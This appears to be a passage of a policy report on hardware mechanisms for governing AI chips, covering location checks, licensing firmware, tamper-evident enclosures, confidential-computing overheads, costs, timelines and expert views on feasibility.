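Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and co-sponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said privately that they could comply but had never put this in writing. Nvidia did not respond to questions about it. A sponsor's recollection of a private meeting is weak evidence, but Nvidia decided in November to require its own tool, which makes it hard to sustain the claim that tracking is unworkable. It is still fair to call tracking "untested" against owners who try to deceive the system.

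Other critics worry about security. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that mandatory location features could give attackers new ways into the systems that use the chips. The timing check only requires the chip to sign a number, but the data centre also has to let the messages through its firewall, and an isolated site would need to open a connection that its operators had deliberately avoided.

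The commercial objection is that buyers may prefer Chinese chips if they think American ones send back information about them. Transformer notes that Huawei's products were still far behind in quality and scale, so many buyers would have had little choice.

### Inspections and other ways to find a missing chip

Avellar and Grunewald compare timed messages with other methods that regulators could introduce within about a year. Their report first appeared in August 2026.

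| Method | Effectiveness, as they rate it | How an owner might cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Check export documents | Low | Forge papers or hide behind shell companies |
| Inspect the site | High | Show dummy servers |
| Watch by fixed video cameras | Medium | Replace the video with an artificial feed |
| Direct staff through the site by video | Medium | Stage the scene or generate the video |
| Ask for randomly chosen chips back | High | Send replicas or swap serial numbers |
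| Time replies to landmark servers | High | Use private fibre or take over a landmark |

The high rating for timed replies depends on the keys staying secret, but the report's discussion of evasion does not cover key extraction. Timed replies are also relatively cheap. Using Brass and Aarne's estimates, Avellar and Grunewald put the firmware at under $1 million and the landmark network at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, also concluded in September 2026 that signals from the chip were the cheapest option in the bill, according to Infobae's account of the MIT Technology Review article.

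Timed replies work best alongside physical checks because each can detect deception that the other misses. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro over an alleged scheme to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, the scheme used non-working replicas with copied labels and serial numbers to deceive inspectors. Such replicas could not have passed a timed check that required them to sign a random number.

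A computer with a stolen key can answer a landmark in place of a missing accelerator, but the owner cannot produce the accelerator. Avellar and Grunewald suggest asking owners to send particular chips to an American embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours. If an owner had diverted a tenth of its chips, 30 random requests would have about a 96 per cent chance of including at least one missing chip. The extra work for owners would be small, since data centres already replace faulty accelerators. In one study of 1,056 accelerators, staff replaced about 0.45 per cent a year.

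### Foster's plan for licensed chips

The Chip Security Act would help the government find a diverted chip but would not stop the chip from working. Foster's 2025 plan would have required regulators to write rules both for tracking chips and for preventing unlicensed ones from starting up, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*. He now says he will introduce a stricter proposal in 2027 that would require advanced chips to have an operating licence and verify it before connecting.

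If location checks were combined with licensing, the authority could refuse to renew a chip's licence until the chip had responded from a permitted place. With 30-day licences, a smuggled chip would stop working within about a month, unless its owner had saved up licences or defeated the check. But if the chip checked its licence only when it joined an outside network, an owner could keep it working in an isolated cluster. Checking the licence at every start, as in Foster's 2025 plan, would prevent this.

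Nvidia has opposed such controls. In August 2025 it said that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025). It argued that hackers could exploit these features. Foster's licences would be public and written into law, so they would not be a secret backdoor but would still let someone other than the owner stop the chip.

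Mistakes would also do more harm, because each false report could shut down an honest customer's accelerator. The unsigned outline recommends comparing measurements over hours or days before acting, and throttling chips only after thoroughly validating the location system. Repeated measurements would filter out brief congestion, but not a change of cable route that slows every reply for weeks.

Fleet Intelligence could supply evidence for a licence decision but could not enforce one, because its agent only reads data and runs on a server that the owner controls. The licence check would have to be in the accelerator's own firmware or circuits. Owners would have an incentive to break that check, because the chip would then work without a licence.

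## What hardening costs and how long it takes

Encrypting a chip's traffic, sealing the chip in an enclosure or redesigning its circuits costs more than checking its location. Researchers have measured how much confidential computing slows accelerators and have calculated the cost of encryption from chip specifications, but most other figures are guesses.

For flexHEG, Petrie and Aarne guess that AI developers would accept extra costs of 1 to 2 per cent in typical cases, 5 per cent if regulations require the device, and 20 per cent with "high-level buy-in". For an owner who has spent $3 billion on 100,000 accelerators at $30,000 each, these come to $30–60 million, $150 million and $600 million respectively. Lost speed is also a cost, because the owner has to buy more chips to do the same work. If every accelerator runs 20 per cent slower, the owner needs 25 per cent more of them.

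### Encryption on paper

Petrie and Aarne calculate the cost of encryption from the number of operations it takes. AES-256, a standard cipher, puts each byte through about 14 rounds of four operations, which they round to 50. Checking that nobody has altered the data adds about half as much again, for a total of 75. An H100 can perform 1.98 × 10<sup>15</sup> 8-bit operations a second, so

$$\text{share of capacity} = \frac{75 \times \text{bytes per second}}{1.98 \times 10^{15}}$$

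| Traffic to encrypt | Gigabytes a second | Share of an H100's capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Direct links to other accelerators (NVLink) | 900 | 3.4% |
| High-bandwidth memory | 3,000 | 11% |
| Connection to the CPU and network card (PCIe) | 128 | 0.5% |

The published PCIe calculation mistakenly shows the memory bandwidth, but its result of 0.5 per cent is correct for the PCIe bandwidth of 128 gigabytes a second.

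This order-of-magnitude estimate assumes encryption could use all of the chip's peak arithmetic, most of which comes from circuits built for multiplying matrices. Dedicated encryption circuits could do the work more efficiently. The estimate also leaves out any time the accelerator spends waiting for encrypted data.

### Confidential computing as measured

Measurements of Nvidia's confidential computing mode include that waiting time. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024) compared models of different sizes. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) tested an H100 that kept swapping models in and out of memory. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured training on four accelerators.

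Three studies followed in 2026. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) ran two language models on one H100 in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*. Yin and Wang (2026) tested Blackwell chips, including the B300, in *The Serialized Bridge*. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* covers a server with eight B200s. The last two studies come from Phala and Confidential.ai, which sell confidential computing.

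| Study | Task | Cost of confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* | Running a 70-billion-parameter model on H100s | Close to zero |
| Martínez Ibarra and colleagues | Swapping models on one H100 | Throughput 45–70% higher without it |
| Lee and colleagues | Training GPT-2-XL on four accelerators | 3.03 times slower, even after tuning |
| Wang and colleagues | Running two models on one H100 at fixed request rates | Throughput 17.7% and 21.1% higher without it |
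| Yin and Wang | Running models on B300s | 13–27% of throughput |
| *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* | Running models on B200s | 1–3% with well-configured software, 30–40% with standard software |
| The same | Training on eight B200s | 10–13% |

The arithmetic hardly slows down. Yin and Wang found that a B300 multiplied matrices at 99.8 per cent of its normal speed. Most of the slowdown when running a model comes from the link between the CPU and the accelerator, where all commands and data now pass through an encrypted channel.

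In the B200 tests, confidential mode increased the time to send the accelerator a command from 3.45 to 15.7 microseconds. One model used about 185 commands for each step of its output, so a step that normally took 4.51 milliseconds took 2.28 milliseconds longer. Its speed fell by a third, from 1,772 to 1,179 tokens (words or parts of words) a second. When the testers bundled all the commands for a simulated step into one, the step took only 4 per cent longer than without confidential mode.

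An operator can therefore recover much of the loss by changing the software. Yin and Wang recovered 57 per cent of it with one setting, although most of their results come from single runs. Until an operator has made such changes, it is safer to plan for the 15 to 25 per cent extra capacity that Wang and colleagues advise than for the 1 to 3 per cent that Confidential.ai achieved.

Training depends more on the links between accelerators. Encryption cut the bandwidth of the B200s' direct links by 10 to 18 per cent, and the testers attribute the whole training loss to this traffic. Making up a 10 to 13 per cent loss would take 11 to 15 per cent more accelerators, which would cost $330–450 million for the $3 billion fleet. That is well above the 5 per cent tolerance but within the 20 per cent one. The result comes from a single server, and none of these tests measured traffic between servers,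 which a large training run also needs.

Sources disagree on whether the figures include the overhead of encrypting memory. Yin and Wang say Nvidia protects the B300's memory by blocking access to it, without encrypting it. The B200 study says data in the accelerator's memory is encrypted, and *Confidential LLM Inference* says the same of the B100. If Yin and Wang are right, the measurements leave out memory encryption, the largest item in Petrie and Aarne's calculation.

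Confidential mode also switches off Nvidia's tools for tracing where a program spends its time, because the traces could leak protected data. Developers would have to find slow code without these tools or do that work on unprotected machines.

None of these studies tested a guarantee processor that reads and approves everything entering the accelerator. Ansari calls the performance loss from that arrangement an open engineering question.

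### The price of a false alarm

No published test gives a false-alarm rate for an enclosure around a modern accelerator at full power, so any cost estimate has to assume one. At the rate in the earlier example, one false alarm per chip every 100 years, an owner whose chips are permanently disabled by each alarm would lose about 5 per cent of the fleet in five years. At one false alarm per chip every 100,000 days (about 274 years), an owner of 100,000 chips would lose one a day, or about $11 million a year. Over five years that is 1.8 per cent of the fleet, near the top of the 1 to 2 per cent range that Petrie and Aarne consider tolerable in typical cases.

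If a training run uses the whole fleet, a false alarm on one chip may also force all the others to wait while the software replaces that chip and restarts the run from the last saved copy. A $30,000 chip used for five years costs about 68 cents an hour, so stopping 100,000 of them for half an hour wastes about $34,000, more than the price of the disabled chip. If staff could reverse the response, they would save the chip, but the others would still have to wait.

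Larger enclosures would not change the average loss if each had the same false-alarm rate as a single-chip enclosure. With 72 chips to a rack, the owner would lose a rack every 72 days instead of a chip every day. But each incident would cost about $2.2 million, and a rack-sized enclosure would probably need more sensors, any of which could trigger by mistake.

O'Gara and colleagues conclude that designers will have to show the mechanisms are highly reliable before chipmakers and their customers adopt them.

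### Repairs and spare accelerators

The number of spare accelerators a sealed enclosure needs depends on how often accelerators fail, and the available estimates of the failure rate differ by a factor of about eleven. In the study of 1,056 accelerators mentioned earlier, staff replaced 0.45 per cent a year. Data from Meta's Llama 3 training run suggest 5 per cent a year, if a quarter of the interruptions required somebody to open the machine.

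| | At 0.45% a year | At 5% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators lost from a sealed rack of 72 in five years | 1.6 | 18 |
| Average capacity missing during that time | 1.1% | 12.5% |
| Repairs a year among 100,000 accelerators, if staff may open the enclosures | 450 | 5,000 |

At the lower rate, two spares per rack would be enough on average. At the higher rate, a rack would need about 24 because the spares can fail too, raising the number of accelerators by a third. Neither calculation includes failed cables, pumps or power supplies inside the enclosure.

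Allowing repairs would make the spare accelerators unnecessary, but somebody the other party trusts would have to watch each repair and reseal the enclosure. Otherwise, an owner could use repairs as cover for tampering. Petrie and Aarne say more investigation is needed into how often maintenance happens in practice and how far operators could reduce it.

### The research budget

Besides its overall budget of $10 million to $100 million, Petrie and Aarne's flexHEG plan estimates the labour for each of its four projects.

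| Project | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Tamper-evident enclosure | 2–10 |
| Guarantee processor | 2–4 to study existing network cards, then 10–40 to design a new circuit |
| Record of the accelerator's computations | About 24 |
| Automatic checks | 4 for simple rules, and at least 10 more for complicated ones |

The total ranges from 42 person-years, with simple rules only, to 92 or more. At an assumed $300,000 per person-year, that is roughly $13–28 million. These labour estimates exclude combining the four parts into one system, and building test chips and hiring outside attackers would cost extra. All the figures are the planners' own judgement, and there is no finished project to compare them with.

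Even $100 million would add only $100 to the price of each accelerator, or 0.3 per cent, if spread over a million of them, and $1,000, or 3.3 per cent, if spread over 100,000. But that money would pay for an enclosure that only reveals tampering. Petrie and Aarne give no budget for one that could stop a state acting openly, and suggest that governments with classified knowledge of hardware security may be better placed to judge whether such an enclosure is possible.

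### Lead times and the 2027 goal

Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that adding flexHEG to all the leading accelerator designs would take one to four years. Nvidia does not publish its design schedules, but according to some sources a major change takes three years. The new chips then have to displace the old ones. Epoch AI estimates that an older generation keeps its frontier role for 2.7 to 3.9 years after a new one appears. Adding that to Petrie and Aarne's estimate gives a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day the chipmaker starts work.

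Ansari cites CNAS's estimates of 18 months to 4 years for development and a further 4 years for wide deployment. The table shows the timeline each estimate would give if work began in January 2027.

| Approach | Time needed | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| Tamper-evident enclosure for existing data centres | 1–3 years | 2028 to 2030 |
| Firmware or added parts, if they are easy to integrate | 2–4 years | 2029 to 2031 |
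| New accelerator designs (Petrie and Aarne) | 3.7–7.9 years | Late 2030 to late 2034 |
| New accelerator designs (CNAS, cited by Ansari) | 5.5–8 years | Mid-2032 to early 2035 |

Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG to be ready for large-scale use by 2027 because companies planned to build huge data centres between 2025 and 2030 and might keep developing AI on the same hardware after that. Their estimates made this unlikely for new accelerator designs. If a chipmaker had started when they published in April 2025, the new chips would have displaced older ones at the end of 2028 at the earliest. There was no complete prototype by late 2026, so large-scale deployment of the full system in 2027 is no longer realistic. Simpler measures such as location checks, ordinary seals and, if chipmakers cooperate, perhaps licensing firmware could still be in use by then.

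Each year of delay leaves more unprotected chips in use. According to Epoch AI figures that Petrie and Aarne cite, the total computing power of installed Nvidia chips grows by a factor of about 2.3 each year. If that continued and every new chip had the mechanism from a certain date, the older chips' share of computing power would fall to 43 per cent after one year, 19 per cent after two and 8 per cent after three. If growth slowed to a factor of 1.5 each year, their share would take about six years to fall to 8 per cent.

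Older chips can remain in use even as their share falls. If none wore out, they could do as much work after three years as on the first day. At the current growth rate, introducing the mechanism two years later would leave 5.3 times as much computing power without it. For this reason, O'Gara and colleagues favour mechanisms that engineers can add to chips already in use.

### Who would pay

Public and philanthropic funders have paid for much of the early research. Chipmakers would have to pay for the redesign and could raise their prices to recover the cost. Lost speed, false alarms and spare accelerators would cost the owner more than the research costs its funders. For one large fleet, the extra accelerators needed to offset the measured slowdown in training would cost $330–450 million, three to four and a half times the upper end of the flexHEG budget.

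Some chip owners already have a reason to pay for part of this hardening. A company that wants to protect its models from theft benefits from encryption and tamper-resistant enclosures. Petrie and Aarne therefore give tamper resistance a lower priority in their plan, because they expect companies to develop it commercially. But the same company gains nothing directly from a licence check or a limit on its training runs.

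Access to more markets could give chipmakers an incentive to adopt these mechanisms. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that governments able to monitor exported chips might have less need to restrict sales to more countries. They doubt that governments would soon lift existing controls in response, because doing so might require extremely high confidence in the mechanism. Chipmakers could also use the mechanisms to enforce their own terms, for example by stopping customers from connecting cheap gaming cards into clusters for AI training.

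Without such a benefit, a government would have to require or subsidise the mechanism. It would probably also pay for inspectors to attend repairs. If a rule required encrypted links during training, the loss measured on B200s would be at least twice what Petrie and Aarne think developers would tolerate to satisfy regulations.

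## What expert panels and reviews judge feasible

Nobody has published a test of a complete governance mechanism on an AI accelerator, so policymakers have to rely partly on expert judgement. Experts can compare options that nobody has built, but they can also all make the same mistake, especially if they have read or helped write the same few papers.

### Who gave the judgements

The report by O'Gara and colleagues is based on the August 2024 workshop. Its ten authors include Gabriel Kulp, lead author of RAND's January 2024 report, and James Petrie, who designed the firmware licence, so some of the people assessing the ideas had also proposed them. The report presents its findings mainly as attacks and open questions for each mechanism. It is a good guide to what specialists considered unsolved, but it does not show how many of them held each view.

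Ansari, working alone, reviewed papers published between 2022 and 2026 and sorted their proposals into 20 mechanisms. Ansari rated a mechanism "currently deployable" if a working prototype or product existed, "near-term" if it needed only engineering, "requires R&D" if it had no working prototype, and "speculative" if it was only a concept. Some mechanisms received two ratings because they have easier and harder versions. Where sources disagreed, Ansari chose the lower rating. No panel of experts checked the results, and Ansari acknowledges that secret work may be further ahead.

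A literature review can also lag behind the products it covers. Ansari says Nvidia's confidential computing does not yet support work spread over several accelerators, and calls this the main limit on using it to verify training. But Nvidia's early version covered eight accelerators a year before this review, and the version announced in January 2026 covers a whole rack. The "requires R&D" rating may still be right, because large training runs fill many racks.

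*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Seven include on-site inspectors and five include tamper-proof cameras, but only four include on-chip verification, four include kill switches and three include firmware-based licensing. These counts show what the proposers want, which may differ from what would work. The eight proposals are also not all independent, since Scher helped write two of them.

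One of the eight is the July 2025 proposal by Baker and colleagues, which sets out six largely independent layers of verification. A full version of any one layer could verify compliance alone, so the others could still work if an on-chip layer were broken. In Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, the proposal includes inspectors, cameras and checks on and off the chip, but no kill switches or licences. It is designed to detect violations and leaves the response to governments.

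### Where the ratings agree

The table compares judgements on four functions. Some reviews did not rate every function separately.

| Source and date | Tamper evidence | Tamper response | Licensing | Secure updating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, January 2024 | Could be enough where inspectors visit occasionally | Full tamper-proofing left to later generations of chips | Early version possible through firmware | No separate rating |
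| *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, July 2024 | Open question | Open question | Open question | Open question |
| Petrie and Aarne, April 2025 | Seals and cameras fairly simple to adapt | States can probably defeat the best enclosures | Firmware and software might be enough to begin | Several signatures proposed, but no rating |
| Ansari, April 2026 | Recommended as the standard, with inspections "currently deployable" | FlexHEG "requires R&D" | "Near-term" with existing security features, "requires R&D" if hardware must enforce it | No separate rating |
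| Koopmanschap and Barten, July 2026 | Inspected sites sufficient if inspectors can also have chips switched off | No separate rating | Would reduce the need for inspectors | No separate rating |

In broadly all the reviews, inspections and seals could come first, followed by licences that rely on existing firmware protections. An enclosure that can stop a state from tampering with the chip would take longest. Scher and Thiergart's 2024 report on verification fits this order, since it puts inspectors before chips that report their own location.

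Ansari also cites two earlier assessments that reached similar conclusions. Barnett and colleagues rated the readiness of on-chip mechanisms as low, because no functional prototypes existed, and that of regular data-centre inspections as high. Sastry and colleagues called enforcement through remote control of hardware "highly speculative".

This agreement is weaker evidence than the number of reviews suggests, because Ansari takes the development times from CNAS and the licensing designs from Petrie, and could repeat a mistake in either source. The lack of ratings for secure updating is also a serious problem, because a licence check in firmware depends on secure updates.

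The flexHEG memo of August 2024 rated some parts of the design as high as level 6 on the technology readiness scale, but others at level 2. Because a complete system cannot be more ready than its least developed essential part, these ratings seem consistent with Ansari's "requires R&D", which covers levels 2 and 3.

Ansari adds a new doubt about embedded off-switches, which is that Petrie's allowance of up to 40,000 transistors for each security block is tight. In smart cards and payment terminals, designers have had to add circuitry to hide the key from side-channel attacks and detect voltage disturbances. But even if each block needed three times as many transistors, 10,000 blocks would use 1.2 billion, or 1.5 per cent of an H100's total. The extra design work and power use may therefore be a bigger problem than the space.

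Ansari is also concerned that governments may run out of time to require changes to AI chips. They can do so only while a few companies in a few countries make nearly all of the chips, and this leverage would shrink if other countries built advanced factories or developers learned to train large models on scattered machines. Ansari estimates that it could fade by about 2032 in a pessimistic case and 2036 in an optimistic one. By CNAS's estimates, new accelerator designs begun in January 2027 would be widespread in mid-2032 at the earliest, which would probably be too late in the pessimistic case. However, the 2032 and 2036 dates are one author's scenarios and can't be verified in advance.

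### The questions of 2024

The table shows how far later work has answered four questions from *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* and four from the August 2024 workshop.

| Question | Raised by | Answer by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| How can tampering with an AI chip be made evident? | *Open Problems* | Partial: radio sensors detected most needles in a running server, but nobody has published a test on a modern accelerator at full power |
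| Can a chip destroy itself when attacked? | *Open Problems* | Partial: explosives destroyed an older accelerator in four of eight tests, with no tamper sensor attached |
| Can a chip enforce its own licence? | *Open Problems* | Partial: Petrie published two designs, but no prototype has faced an outside attack |
| Can governance firmware be updated securely while the chip runs? | *Open Problems* | None reported |
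| Can TEEs cover training on many accelerators? | Workshop | Partial: Nvidia announced protection for a rack, but large runs need many racks |
| Can a monitor recognise AI training that the owner has disguised? | Workshop | None reported: Ansari found no systematic test |
| What limits on cluster size and connection speed would work? | Workshop | None reported: Ansari found no analysis of limits that would stop frontier training but allow other large computing jobs |
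| Can staff replace a broken chip in a fixed group without weakening the limit? | Workshop | Partial, on paper: in flexHEG, an authority could approve keys for a new list of devices |

None of the eight questions has a full answer. The partial answers mostly concern single components, and there has been least progress on the questions about an owner who actively cheats. Builders can demonstrate a sensor by themselves, but they need a capable opponent, many accelerators and permission to publish the failures to learn whether a monitor can recognise disguised training.

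The question about cluster limits has also become harder since the workshop. According to Ansari, start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on machines on different continents, over ordinary internet connections. In one project, the machines exchanged results only once every 38 minutes. A limit strict enough to prevent this could interfere with ordinary network traffic. O'Gara and colleagues expect decentralised training to affect licences and location checks less than cluster limits, because licences and location checks work on each chip separately.

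### Heim's case for lower expectations

Lennart Heim, who researches the governance of computing power, has argued for tempering enthusiasm about hardware-enabled mechanisms, partly because software or firmware may work as well. If he is right, governments could avoid waiting years for new chips and could apply the mechanisms to machines already in use.

Research on cloud companies by Heim and colleagues gives some support to this view. According to Ansari's summary, cloud companies already record how many accelerators a customer uses, for how long and how they are connected, and regulators could use these records. Heim and colleagues rate this as "highly feasible". Software classifiers have used similar data to recognise AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten kinds of model. A cloud company can also suspend a customer's account without relying on any mechanism in the chip.

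These methods work because the customer never touches the hardware. They are much less useful if the cloud company itself is cheating, and they do not cover organisations that run their own accelerators. A customer can also split a training run among several companies so that none sees the whole run. Ansari found no systematic test of the classifiers against customers who disguise their work.

Part of the disagreement is over what counts as a hardware-enabled mechanism. O'Gara and colleagues define the term broadly enough to include a firmware update that uses a chip's existing secure boot or TEE, such as Petrie's first licensing design. Supporters therefore accept that firmware is the quickest way to begin, and disagree with Heim only if he thinks firmware would also be enough against an owner with a laboratory.

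Petrie argues that a sophisticated physical attack could target a single point of failure. RAND, as quoted by Ansari, likewise found that the H100's existing protections "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack". O'Gara and colleagues have a similar concern about the software that operators use to manage clusters. This software can already report how the machines are connected, but an owner might be able to alter it cheaply.

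These replies identify a weakness in firmware without showing that new hardware would remove it. Better hardware would be worth waiting for only if it withstood attacks that defeat firmware, and builders have yet to demonstrate this on an accelerator. Heim's point therefore holds for the next few years, at least where cloud companies cooperate or owners fear being caught.

Supporters also answer general scepticism by pointing to existing products. CNAS (2024) mentions that, besides the iPhone and Google's data centres, defence products widely use variants of these mechanisms. These examples are good evidence that companies can build and operate the mechanisms, but weaker evidence that they would withstand a hostile owner, since armed forces and Google want the protection on their own machines to work.

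Heim, with Markus Anderljung and Haydn Belfield, also warned that intrusive controls on computing could infringe civil liberties and entrench existing inequalities of power. Choosing between firmware and hardware does not resolve this concern. O'Gara and colleagues agree that governments could misuse badly designed mechanisms for surveillance. They propose that the chip report only selected facts, such as the amount of computation, without revealing the customer's code or data. This would protect secrets, but whoever issues the licences would still have power over the chip's owner.

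### Does tamper evidence suffice?

Ansari thinks governance hardware needs to meet two standards. For companies and non-state groups, cheating should cost more than compliance. For states, it is enough that tampering leaves evidence for inspectors, as in nuclear safeguards. On this view, governments can start with seals and inspections without waiting for an unbreakable enclosure.

Ansari acknowledges that the nuclear comparison has limits. Chips are not radioactive, so border guards cannot detect them with passive sensors. The International Atomic Energy Agency also took decades to develop its methods.

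Koopmanschap and Barten describe an inspection system in which all AI accelerators above an agreed total would go into monitored buildings, where inspectors would have continuing physical access. Cameras, power meters, network sensors and checks on the chips would monitor the work, and inspectors would rerun samples of it. If inspectors still could not tell whether a chip was complying, the operator would switch it off and inspectors would verify that it stayed off. In the worst case, the whole building would shut down. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this to be technically sufficient. On-chip mechanisms would mainly make the system cheaper and let permitted work continue.

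Koopmanschap and Barten's argument is convincing as long as the state allows the inspections. But the operator controls the power supply, and a state that leaves the agreement can expel the inspectors and order the operator to switch everything back on. They assess only technical feasibility and leave aside conflicts over sovereignty, which decide the outcome when a state is openly hostile.

By contrast, Petrie and colleagues wanted flexHEG to resist tampering even by states. This matters because Ansari's own ratings place hardware off-switches among the mechanisms best suited to a treaty. An off-switch no longer restrains a state that has removed it, however clear the evidence of removal.

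Nobody has shown that denial is achievable. Petrie and Aarne doubt that anyone can yet stop a state that attacks openly, as does Longview Philanthropy. Ansari expects physical attacks to be too laborious to repeat on thousands of chips, but no published trials confirm this. An owner who only wants to join separate clusters needs to alter just a few chips.

The two positions are easier to compare by how much time each gives other governments to respond. Suppose a state has 100,000 accelerators, each sustaining 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second. Together they could complete a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about 29 days. If the state expels inspectors on the first day of the run, other governments have about 29 days to respond. If it cheats in secret and inspectors come once a month, it might finish before anyone notices.

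If the same accelerators needed a new licence every seven days and the licence check held, the state could complete at most about 24 per cent of the run after its last renewal. If the state could break the check, an attack that takes five hours of machine time per chip would still occupy 100 machines for 208 days before all the accelerators were unlocked, though half would be ready after 104. A shared firmware flaw could reduce the delay to almost nothing. The state could also develop its method secretly on spare chips before leaving the agreement, so designers should count only the work it must repeat on each accelerator towards the delay.

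Denial is therefore a matter of degree. A mechanism that takes a state six months to bypass could be valuable, even though it fails the flexHEG memo's requirement that no bypass be possible. But the figures of five hours and 100 machines are invented, and real values would have to come from attacks on complete accelerators.

Inspections are also limited to sites that inspectors know about, which better seals cannot fix. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that efforts to find hidden chips will fail before controls on known chips do. They cite Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Researchers had located the buildings that house about 15 per cent of these chips and had identified the owners of 15.7 million. That search covered only large, visible sites, so a government could find more. But satellites may miss buildings that use less than 10 megawatts, which is enough power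 for roughly 10,000 H100s.

Licences could help with hidden chips because those chips would still need renewals. A state would have to unlock them or keep them supplied with licences obtained for other chips. There is therefore some case for denying licences even where inspections work well. Licences would not help with hidden chips sold before licence checks existed.
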